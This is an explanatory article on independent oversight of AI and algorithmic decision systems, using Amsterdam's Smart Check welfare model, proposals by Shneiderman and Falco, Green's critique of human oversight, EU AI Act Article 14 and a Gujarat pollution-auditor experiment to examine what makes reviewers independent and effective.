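# Independent oversight of AI systems and the value of differing perspectives in review

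## Who reviews AI systems, and at what stage

Independent oversight of an AI system is review, with some power to act on the result, by people separate from those who build, sell or run the system. Governments and companies use AI to screen job applicants, fly aircraft on autopilot, price insurance and pick out benefit claims for checking. Many of them test these systems only themselves, or not at all. Critics of that arrangement have looked for models of outside review in older fields such as building inspection, bank supervision, air-crash investigation and financial auditing. They disagree about which outsiders should review AI systems and how early the review should start.

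### A welfare model and its reviewers

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that scored each new welfare application by how likely it was to merit an investigation. A high score sent the application to investigators rather than rejecting it. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. The designers (the people who build a system or decide how it will be used) trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023 and abandoned it that November, according to the account by three news organisations in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair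 Welfare AI* (2025).

Amsterdam built the system in house, so its own analysts were the first to review it. If the city had bought the system, the vendor's testers would have done this. The city's data protection officer, who worked elsewhere in the organisation, also reviewed the project and approved it. So did the consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract worth €35,000, and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, a public body. Academics at the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab advised the city too, and the lab's director warned that a model trained on old investigations would reproduce old biases.

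The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other outsiders, represented the people whom the model would score. The council objected, and in March 2022 asked the city to stop. Journalists examined the system through a public records request in 2023. A regulator could in principle have reviewed it too. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of UK regulators, noted in 2022 that many regulators already have powers to audit algorithms during an investigation.

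The city's analysts looked mainly at the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the journalists' account of their method, gives that share for the original model as 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch ones. The analysts then changed how much weight each past case carried in training, and most of the gap went away. In the live pilot, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and the investigations were hardly more likely to find anything.

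The journalists also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that the designers' correction for nationality had widened this gap for full-time parents. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

### Kinds of review and when they happen

An *audit* is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated claims or standards. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, distinguishes audits before deployment, which test a system on the uses its makers expect, from audits after deployment, which examine what it actually did. Insiders and outsiders can do either, but outsiders can audit a system before deployment only if they are invited or the law requires it. The journalists' work on Smart Check was an external audit, and it shows how much cooperation even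 a late audit can need. European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent the journalists totals. The journalists acknowledged that they had to trust the city, which could have sent false numbers, though they saw no sign that it had.

*Evaluation* is the looser word, for any test, at any stage, of what a system can do or how it behaves. Diakopoulos suggests it as the more honest label when a product team examines its own work. However, the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* found no settled meaning for "algorithmic audit", which in laws and policies may mean a company's self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data.

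*Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail. It should happen mainly before deployment, when a failure does less harm, though testers can keep attacking a live system. A red team testing Smart Check might have written false applications designed to avoid being flagged, or honest ones designed to be flagged. Ordinary testing on past cases would miss both problems if nobody had yet submitted similar applications.

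In an *impact assessment*, reviewers consider in advance whom a system could harm and whether its use is acceptable at all. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published a framework for public agencies to carry out such assessments, partly so that affected communities could examine the claims made for a system. Even a careful assessment made before deployment can be out of date within months. Amsterdam carried out several assessments before its pilot, including one on data protection and one on human rights. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, also states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim remained in the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot had given the city reason to doubt it, though the system's status was listed as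 "Out of use".

*Incident investigation* comes after harm or a near miss. Investigators use witness testimony, physical evidence and whatever the system recorded to work out what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. They can only start once somebody has noticed an incident, which is a limit for a system like Smart Check, because a slightly raised rate of mistaken flags among parents is harder to notice than an aircraft crash.

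All five examine the system. A caseworker who checks a flag before acting on it examines only one application, so the caseworker in the Amsterdam case is not one of the reviewers, although terms such as "human in the loop" can make the two roles easy to confuse.

### Shneiderman's argument for independent oversight

In a November 2016 opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued for outside review at every stage. His premise, quoted in Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*, was that algorithms had become "increasingly vital to national economies, defense, and healthcare systems". When they fail, as in sudden stock-market crashes driven by automated trading, it can be extremely hard to find out why.

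In the 2017 Science Friday radio interview *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, Shneiderman also discussed developers' incentives. Most software contracts contain a "hold harmless" clause, which frees the developer from liability for damage. Software developers therefore have much less reason to fear lawsuits or scrutiny from insurers than a builder whose house could collapse. Shneiderman wanted those contracts changed as well, because responsibility, in his view, always lies with the people who design, sell or operate the algorithm.

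The remedy has three parts, and slides from a lecture by Shneiderman (2017), *Algorithmic Accountability*, set them beside existing institutions.

*Planning oversight* comes before deployment. It is modeled on the zoning board, which reviews the plans for a house before anyone builds it; an inspector later certifies the finished house as fit to live in. The slides also mention planning commissions and environmental impact statements. Reviewers would treat an algorithm the same way if it could do damage and many people would use it. Shneiderman admitted that software had no equivalent of the building code that inspectors check plans against, and thought that writing the rules, industry by industry, would take a decade or more.

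*Continuous monitoring* reviews a system while it is in use, much as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises banks while they operate. The argument for it is that a system can pass every test and then face changed conditions. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks well at first. Its programmers had not foreseen changes in search algorithms and users' behaviour, and Google withdrew the site after two years. Smart Check's reversal between testing and pilot is a similar case that developed faster.

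*Retrospective analysis of disasters* is modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States and publishes what it learns. Congress made it independent of other government agencies and funds it separately because it often investigates their work. Shneiderman pointed out that the NTSB makes recommendations but is not a regulator, so others decide whether to comply. That makes it the easiest of the three institutions to copy without new rules for industry. But it relies on flight recorders, and in 2017 algorithms had no standard way to log what they did, and there were no good tools for reading a log a billion lines long.

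At all three stages in the lecture slides, it matters how independent the reviewers are, with subpoena power as one sign of independence, and whether anyone can enforce their recommendations. Shneiderman insisted that investigators need enough power to obtain the facts and a duty to report publicly. The interview does not settle the question of enforcement.

This argument is mostly analogy, and the analogies are good where everyone agrees on what failure looks like, such as a house falling down or a plane crashing. Smart Check is harder to judge because whether it was unfair depended on which of several definitions of fairness one picked, and narrowing the gap on the city's chosen measure widened it on another. An inspector could have told Amsterdam that its model broke a rule if there had been one, but choosing the rule is a different job, closer to politics.

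### From a safety board to independent audits

In a May 2017 lecture at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board that would review high-stakes algorithms, disclose how they work, investigate their failures and report to the public. The board was not created, and at a 2019 workshop covered by GeekWire, Shneiderman again proposed the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a model for a federal AI watchdog. A later essay, excerpted in Maryland Today's *UMD Human-Computer Interaction Expert Says Faulty Machine Learning Algorithms Risk Safety*, still treats the board as an open question and suggests that the Food and Drug Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission, accounting firms or insurers could perhaps do the work instead. Meanwhile, the NTSB had done some of this work itself when it examined Tesla's driver-assistance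 software after a fatal crash in 2016.

Over the same years, Shneiderman came to include potential overseers well beyond government. The February 2020 paper names regulators, professional bodies, certifiers, accounting firms and insurers. It also names "companies with proven capacity to build, operate, and maintain technology", an odd choice because it would let designers join their own overseers. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020), published that October, drops the companies from the list and adds civil society groups and research institutes.

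The fullest version of the idea came in 2021 from Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*. The 20 authors included a former NTSB chairman and an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re. Their complaint was that the world had plenty of ethical principles for AI (they cite a survey of 84 sets) and little means of enforcing any. They proposed three requirements that an outside auditor could check:

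- a risk *assessment* before the system goes into use;
- an *audit trail*, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that lets investigators reconstruct a failure;
- *adherence* to the rules of each place and industry where the system operates.

Falco and colleagues modeled AI auditing on financial accounting. The United States adopted common accounting principles in 1973, regulators soon required listed companies to follow them, and investors now generally trust audited accounts, despite frauds such as Enron. AI auditors would likewise apply rules that a system either meets or fails. Three parties could make companies submit to audits. Insurers could refuse to cover an unaudited fleet of self-driving cars. Courts could treat the lack of an audit as negligence when somebody gets hurt. Government agencies could require audits or encourage them with tax incentives. For disputed cases, Falco and colleagues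 wanted a national oversight board in each industry, and they accepted the drawback of having many small regulators.

Pass-or-fail rules make audits cheap to repeat and easy to compare, but they also limit an audit to what the rule-writers thought of. Amsterdam had assessments, documentation and bias tests for Smart Check, and an auditor with a checklist might well have passed it just before the pilot. Falco and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They want assessments to consider everyone a system might affect, because developers can be unintentionally blind to some risks, but they do not explain how a compliance rule would capture that.

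Their scheme was not adopted in full. A year later the DRCF still described algorithmic audits as uncommon and the market for them as immature. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) observed that government initiatives in the United States, Britain and France focused on how to evaluate the models themselves, and called for boards to set standards for auditing. The idea of using insurers has lasted better. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has since founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote outside audits of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The Decoder reported that pressure from insurers and business customers might lead to audits where governments do not require them. Shneiderman's three stages have also come into general use. CSIRO's *Independent Oversight*, a guide from Australia's national science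 agency, lists an oversight board's tasks as planning review, continuous monitoring and the analysis of failures or near misses.

### Two claims about outside reviewers

These proposals rest on the claim that outsiders find faults which designers miss. Smart Check only partly supports it. The journalists found a bias against parents that the city had not looked for. But the city's own analysts found the first model's bias against foreigners and men, and the city's pilot exposed the reversal. Deloitte, which was also an outsider, gave its approval.

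Another claim is that outside reviewers who differ from one another find more faults than those who are alike. In Amsterdam, the professional reviewers supported the model, but the welfare recipients' council opposed it. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate, and its criticism led the city to drop some variables, including age. The council seems to have noticed problems that the trained reviewers missed. But it might have opposed any such model, as the project's manager believed, and a reviewer who always objects will be right whenever a project fails. Telling these explanations apart requires cases and experiments beyond Amsterdam in which someone counted the faults each reviewer found and checked whether they were real.

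## What "independent oversight" means, and how it differs from looser terms

Independent oversight means oversight by people who are separate from the system's makers and operators and have some power over what happens next, such as the power to block a launch, order a correction or make the organisation answer in public. Amsterdam's Participation Council was separate but lacked that power, since the city could ignore its request to stop the project. City officials could have stopped the project, but they were running it.

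The review can happen at any stage and may cover the code, the data, the results or the organisation. Laws, companies and researchers more often use other terms, most of which leave open who the reviewer is or what the reviewer can do.

| Term | Who checks | What they check | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A person, usually on the staff of the organisation using the system | Usually single outputs | During use | To override an output, at least on paper |
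| Human in the loop | Any person | A model's training, or single outputs | Development or use | Anything from a veto to a click |
| Control | A person or a program | Whether the system stays within limits | Before and during use | To limit or stop the system |
| Accountability | Open | Who answers for a failure | Usually afterwards | Penalties, if somebody can impose them |
| Transparency | Anyone who cares to look | Whatever the organisation discloses | Open | None |
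| Responsible AI | Often the company itself | Its conduct against its principles | Any stage | Whatever the company grants |
| External review | Outsiders, who may have a stake in the result | Whatever the invitation covers | Any stage | Possibly none |
| Independent oversight | People separate from those who build, sell or run the system | Open | Any stage | Some power to act on the result |

### The looser terms

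*Human in the loop* is probably the vaguest term. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, executives at the insurance and consulting group Marsh McLennan, noted in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that people use it both for supervising a model's training and for checking its answers to customers. The term also doesn't specify who the human is or what authority they have. A company that screens job applications with AI might choose a recruiter, who knows what a good applicant looks like, or an engineer, who knows where the tool tends to fail. Either might have the authority to overrule the tool, or might only be able to report a problem.

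A variant, *human on the loop*, describes someone who watches a system run and steps in if necessary. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) objected that policymakers had adopted the term to move people further from the systems.

*Control* and *oversight* often appear together in laws and standards as if they meant the same thing. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, tried to distinguish them, starting from research on company boards. One definition they quote from that research describes oversight as monitoring others "and not doing things directly", while control includes the capacity to start, restrict or end an action. In their own scheme, control happens before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures, as a fixed limit on the dose from a medical infusion pump does. Oversight happens afterwards,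 or at the level of management and policy, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to be more careful next time. Examples include appeals against automated decisions, accident reports and legal liability.

The line between the two is blurry in places. Manheim and Homewood count red teaming before launch as oversight even though it can prevent harm, and they note that it does so only if somebody then uses a control to fix what the testers found. They also accept that one arrangement can fall under either heading, depending on how the "system" is defined. An inspector at the end of an automated production line oversees the machines from outside, but is also a human in the loop of the whole factory and part of how it controls its output. A manager can therefore change what an arrangement is called by redefining the system's boundary, which is one reason Manheim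 and Homewood want organisations to document which risks each check addresses and how the check could fail.

Manheim and Homewood's distinction depends on what people do and when, not on who employs them. A company could use only its own employees for most of the oversight methods on their list, including red teaming, audits before launch and reviews of past errors.

*Accountability* concerns who answers for a failure, and an organisation can decide that without anyone having looked for failures. Manheim and Homewood treat accountability as a further requirement, which oversight can support but does not guarantee. *Transparency* gives people information they can check but does not require anyone to check it. For example, Amsterdam's doubtful claim about equal treatment remained uncorrected in a public register.

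*Responsible AI* covers nearly everything a company might do to behave well. CSIRO lists independent oversight as one practice under that heading, so a company could adopt many of the others without involving outsiders. CSIRO defines independent oversight as requiring a board of experts with no conflicts of interest, but does not give the board power to compel a fix. The term *external review* does not imply that power either, and it also allows for reviewers with conflicts of interest.

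### How well people check individual decisions

The most common of these terms in law is *human oversight*. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), the researcher Johann Laux gave two typical reasons for having human oversight. A radiologist can check an AI system's diagnosis, and someone reviewing a prediction of future crime can notice that the system has raised a person's risk score because of their neighbourhood.

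Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, asked whether people can provide human oversight, which Green defines as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. An example is a judge deciding whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant. Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, academic and news coverage of AI regulation, and documents about two controversial kinds of American risk-scoring tool, one for criminal justice and one for child welfare. The search produced 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about the risk-scoring tools. Green then sorted them by the main principle each set out for human involvement.

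Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many other countries have imitated. Green thinks these restrictions achieve little, because in courts and child protection a person usually makes the final decision already. Elsewhere, an agency can escape the restriction by having somebody approve whatever the machine proposes. Twelve of the laws also let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision, but by then the harm may have happened, and many people will not know that they can ask.

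Fourteen documents emphasise the discretion of the person using the tool. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores reports of child abuse and neglect, told its critics that supervisors had "full discretion" over which calls to pursue. Ten of the fourteen are the documents about risk-scoring tools, and Green chose those ten because the tools were controversial. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how common each approach is among policies in general.

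Discretion helps only if people use it well, and much of the research Green reviews suggests they don't. People tend to defer to automated advice (*automation bias*). They overlook problems the machine did not flag, and they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they actually were. When people do overrule an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them, and judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

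The remaining seven documents ask for "meaningful" human involvement. None of them defines it precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements. The reviewer should have the competence and authority to overrule the algorithm, should understand how it works, and should weigh all the other relevant information. Judges have long had the authority, with the results just described. In some experiments, explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and in another, showing people how a model worked made them worse at noticing its errors. Reviewers also struggle to weigh the other information. Automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to double-check, and in simulated cases a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

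Some of the evidence is more favorable to human oversight. Green cites a 2020 evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their tool's errors. Algorithmic advice can also make people's predictions more accurate overall, even if they are bad at judging when to ignore it. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's may also improve their oversight. Green does not combine these findings into one estimate. Overall, the evidence shows that no agency should take human oversight for granted, but it does not support Green's bluntest claim, that people are unable to do it.

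### False security and misplaced blame

A check that doesn't work can be worse than none if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness but still allowed judges to consult it when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of the concerns about it. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to affect any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough.

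Human oversight also gives an organisation somebody to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies that produced the system blamed the officers, and the chief called their investigative work "sloppy". The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but it was the chief and the vendors who had chosen to equip the department with the software.

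Better human checking would not settle every complaint either. Some critics of facial recognition and predictive policing object to the surveillance itself, which a more accurate system may do better. Green adds that an effective human check would make it harder to argue that an agency should not use such a system at all.

### Green's alternative

Green proposes that oversight start earlier, with whether an agency should use an algorithm at all, and calls this *institutional oversight*. The agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on judging individual circumstances, and how accurate and fair tests have shown the algorithm to be. If a decision needs much individual judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.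 If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could do most of the decision-making, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

An agency planning to rely on a human check would have to prove that the check works. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the tool. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by looking for racial disparities in the cases where officials overrule the algorithm.

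The agency would then publish its justification and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green's model for cities is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. It requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval. National agencies could invite public comments and respond to them, as American regulators do when they write new rules.

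This would give reviewers real power, because the agency could not go ahead without them. The separation is weaker, because the agency writes the report and runs the experiments with its developers, so the council or the public reviews a case prepared by the system's supporters. Amsterdam could have written a persuasive report on Smart Check before the pilot, and much would have depended on whether councillors had the time and expertise to question it. Green concedes that getting the public properly involved in such decisions remains an open problem.

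### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in employment, education and access to essential services. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those assigned to do so must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

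A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, welcome the attention to psychology but doubt that the provision will do much. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and the Act requires only that people can be aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy if, as Green reports, the bias survives training and instructions. The duty also falls on the provider, although the bias appears among the staff of the *deployer*, the organisation using the system. Enforcement would be difficult too, because to prove that an official relied too heavily on a system, a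 regulator would often need to know the right decision, which in many cases nobody can determine. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research, and want both providers and deployers to be held responsible.

The Act lets the deployer choose the overseers, who must have the necessary skills but can be its own employees. A welfare office could comply with Article 14 by giving its caseworkers a well-designed screen, some training and permission to reject the system's advice.

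None of this applies yet. The EU had planned to start enforcing the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but that July it passed an amendment postponing the date, as the National Law Review reported. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

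### Attempts to make human oversight work

Researchers and regulators have become more specific about what a useful human check requires. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, made Green's point more mildly. It warned that adding a person to a decision does not by itself produce better outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025). It also lists mistaken assumptions, including that operators have the authority to decide and that they have a practical way to override the system.

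Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that human oversight fails easily and examine what would make it effective. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding form is a handover, in which a person takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Catching errors is harder, because somebody has to recognise a wrong answer and have a workable way to correct it. Getting people and AI to perform better together than either does alone is hardest, because people must correct the wrong outputs without changing the right ones.

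They also argue that checking single outputs is often not enough. In one of their examples, a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist can correct one patient's report, but only someone who monitors many patients, such as a developer who can retrain the model, can spot that it has become less accurate over time. A compliance officer might use patient reports to insist on retraining. A similar arrangement in Amsterdam might have caught the bias against parents, which no caseworker could have seen in a single file.

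Gaube and colleagues define "human oversight" very broadly, which brings it closer to independent oversight. But the radiologist and the compliance officer work at the hospital, and the developer is one of the system's designers. Gaube and colleagues offer a definition, a template for documenting who does what, and a list of open research questions. They don't report a trial in which using the template reduced harm. They also warn of an "illusion" of human control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so, as Green saw in Detroit.

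### The argument for the term

Nobody seems to have argued for the term "independent oversight" itself. Shneiderman and CSIRO use it, but they argue for the institutions it describes. The closest thing to an argument about wording is Shankar's submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Shankar complained that the board's classification of oversight had no criterion for whether the oversight is independent of the system it oversees. In one of the board's examples, a person steps in when the AI has low confidence in its output, so a confident mistake would never reach anyone. The objection is good, but it concerns independence from the software, which a reviewer could have while working for the designers.

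A case for the term therefore has to combine points that Green, Manheim and Homewood and others made for different purposes:

1. Some faults lie in a system's design, or in the decision to use it, and nobody can find or fix them by checking one output at a time.
2. People who build, sell or run a system have reasons to overlook such faults or keep quiet about them.
3. Finding a fault does no good unless somebody has the power to act on it.
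4. A term that includes both separation and power makes it harder to pass off a weaker arrangement as a safeguard.

The evidence for premise 1 is good. The bias against parents in Amsterdam was one such fault, and Detroit's detectives could not have made the facial recognition system accurate by being more careful. Premise 2 is plausible, and Manheim and Homewood also note that companies have incentives to hide failures, or at least not to search hard for them. These incentives are a reason to expect outsiders to find more failures, but we need evidence to know whether they do.

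Premise 3 is true, but it shows only that somebody must have the power to act, not that the reviewer must. The National Transportation Safety Board, for instance, leaves action to others. A reviewer who publishes findings may also get results through voters, customers or courts. The definition therefore requires only *some* power, and a duty on the organisation to reply publicly can be enough.

Premise 4 is the only one about words, and it is the weakest. Lawmakers who saw that a human could rubber-stamp a decision have already tried to fix a vague term by adding an adjective, asking for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found seven documents that did this, and none contained a precise definition. "Independent" could become just as vague. Companies already use it for auditors they choose and pay, and in financial reporting that is the ordinary meaning of "independent auditor". To know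 whether a review is independent, people will still have to ask who appointed the reviewer and who can dismiss them.

"Oversight" can also mean a mistake that somebody failed to notice, but the more serious problem with the term is that it need not imply any authority. The definition from research on company boards that Manheim and Homewood quote is about monitoring others, and CSIRO's review board has no stated power to enforce anything. Anyone who uses "independent oversight" to include authority is adding that condition, and should say so. "Independent review with power to stop the system" would be clearer, but it is long and would exclude reviewers who can only demand a public answer.

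Another objection is that outside reviewers usually arrive too late to help the person operating the machine. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer whom the Carnegie Council cites as a "human in the loop", judged a warning of an American missile attack to be a false alarm. A review board that meets every three months could not have done that. His case is a good reason to keep human checks on individual decisions, and Green does not want to abolish them. But "independent oversight" and "human in the loop" still mean different things, because an outside reviewer can examine whether the human check works, and the person doing the checking is badly placed to judge that.

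Independent reviewers may also lack the knowledge that someone gains by working on a system for years, and the term "independent oversight" does not specify how to weigh independence against that knowledge. Manheim and Homewood argue that reviewers must understand a system to detect its failures. A second look can catch a slip by someone who understands the system, but it will not make up for a lack of understanding. CSIRO also warns that qualified experts may be hard to find for an outside board.

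### Five borderline cases

A caseworker who confirms or rejects a model's fraud flags before an investigation begins can protect an applicant from a mistaken flag. This is human oversight but not independent oversight, because the caseworker works for the agency that runs the model and cannot change or suspend it. That would be true even if the caseworker rejected half the flags, though so many rejections would be useful evidence for someone with the power to review the model.

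The term "ethics board" doesn't specify whether a board is separate from the company or has any power over it. If its members are employees who can block a product, the board has power but isn't separate, and Manheim and Homewood would call it internal governance. If they are outsiders who can only advise, it is external review. To provide independent oversight, the board would need outside members whom the company cannot easily remove, and some power over the company, such as a binding vote or a right to publish its objections.

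A journalist who has only public data is about as separate from the designers as a reviewer can be. A damaging story sometimes ends a project, but the organisation has no duty to hand over data, answer questions or change anything, so the journalist's review is independent but is not oversight. Lighthouse Reports did better in Amsterdam only because the city chose to cooperate.

Oversight can be independent without being external. In the United States, inspectors general work inside the federal agencies they investigate, but they report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. They can demand documents and publish their findings, though they cannot order the agency to stop using a system. An inspector general who examined an agency's fraud model would provide independent oversight as defined here, but not under a definition that requires the power to compel a fix.

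An auditor paid by the company is the hardest of the five to classify. The auditor works for a different firm, did not build the system and may know a great deal about it. Refusing to approve the system could also have consequences, if an insurer or a regulator insists on a clean audit. But the company chose the auditor and can choose another next year, and the auditor presumably wants to be rehired. Whether this is independent oversight depends on how much separation remains when the company pays the auditor.

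## What makes a reviewer independent

Independence has several parts, and a reviewer can have some of them without the others. An auditor paid by the company it audits, for example, may own none of the company's shares, may never have worked there, and may be free to publish whatever the audit finds.

### Six conditions

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and an honest test would find that it recommends a dangerous dose in 3 of every 100 conversations. At least six things could keep the public from ever learning that number.

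*Ownership* is the most obvious threat to a reviewer's independence. A reviewer with shares in the company loses money if the number is published, and may decide that 3 in 100 is too few to mention in the summary. A reviewer owned by a competitor may be tempted to exaggerate its importance.

Payment can also affect a reviewer's independence. If the fee depends on a pass, the reviewer has a reason to count borderline answers as safe and so report fewer unsafe ones. A flat fee removes that reason, but the hope of getting next year's contract may still encourage the reviewer to be lenient.

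How a company selects its reviewer can distort the finding even if every reviewer is honest. For example, a company might ask five firms how they would test its chatbot and hire the one with the easiest questions. That firm could then truthfully report that it found no dangerous answers, and nothing in its accounts or staff list would reveal the problem.

A reviewer who helped design a system can share its designers' blind spots. Someone who helped build the chatbot's safety filter will probably test the drugs on the filter's list and forget those missing from it. A reviewer who hopes to join the company next year may also be too lenient.

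The results of a good test can still be reported misleadingly. If the company has *control over publication*, it can announce that the chatbot answered safely 97% of the time and keep the examples of dangerous doses confidential. Without *protection from retaliation*, a reviewer who fears a lawsuit or losing access to the company's next product may describe those doses as "occasional inaccuracies."

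The city of Amsterdam paid Deloitte but not the journalists, who published what they liked. However, the city could have ended the journalists' tests at any time.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

It is usually hard to tell how much a conflict of interest has changed a report, because nobody knows what an honest reviewer would have written. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by having a second team repeat the measurements.

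In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

The scheme had safeguards: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a real audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

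The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the real cost of measuring.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
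4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors under that system had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found 59%. Auditors had placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a range that is legal but not suspiciously clean, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors reported a reading as legal 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did.

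Under the new system, that gap shrank to about 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of their airborne particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

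About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the comparison plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

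Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power over 70% of the time. For plants less than 1.5 times over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

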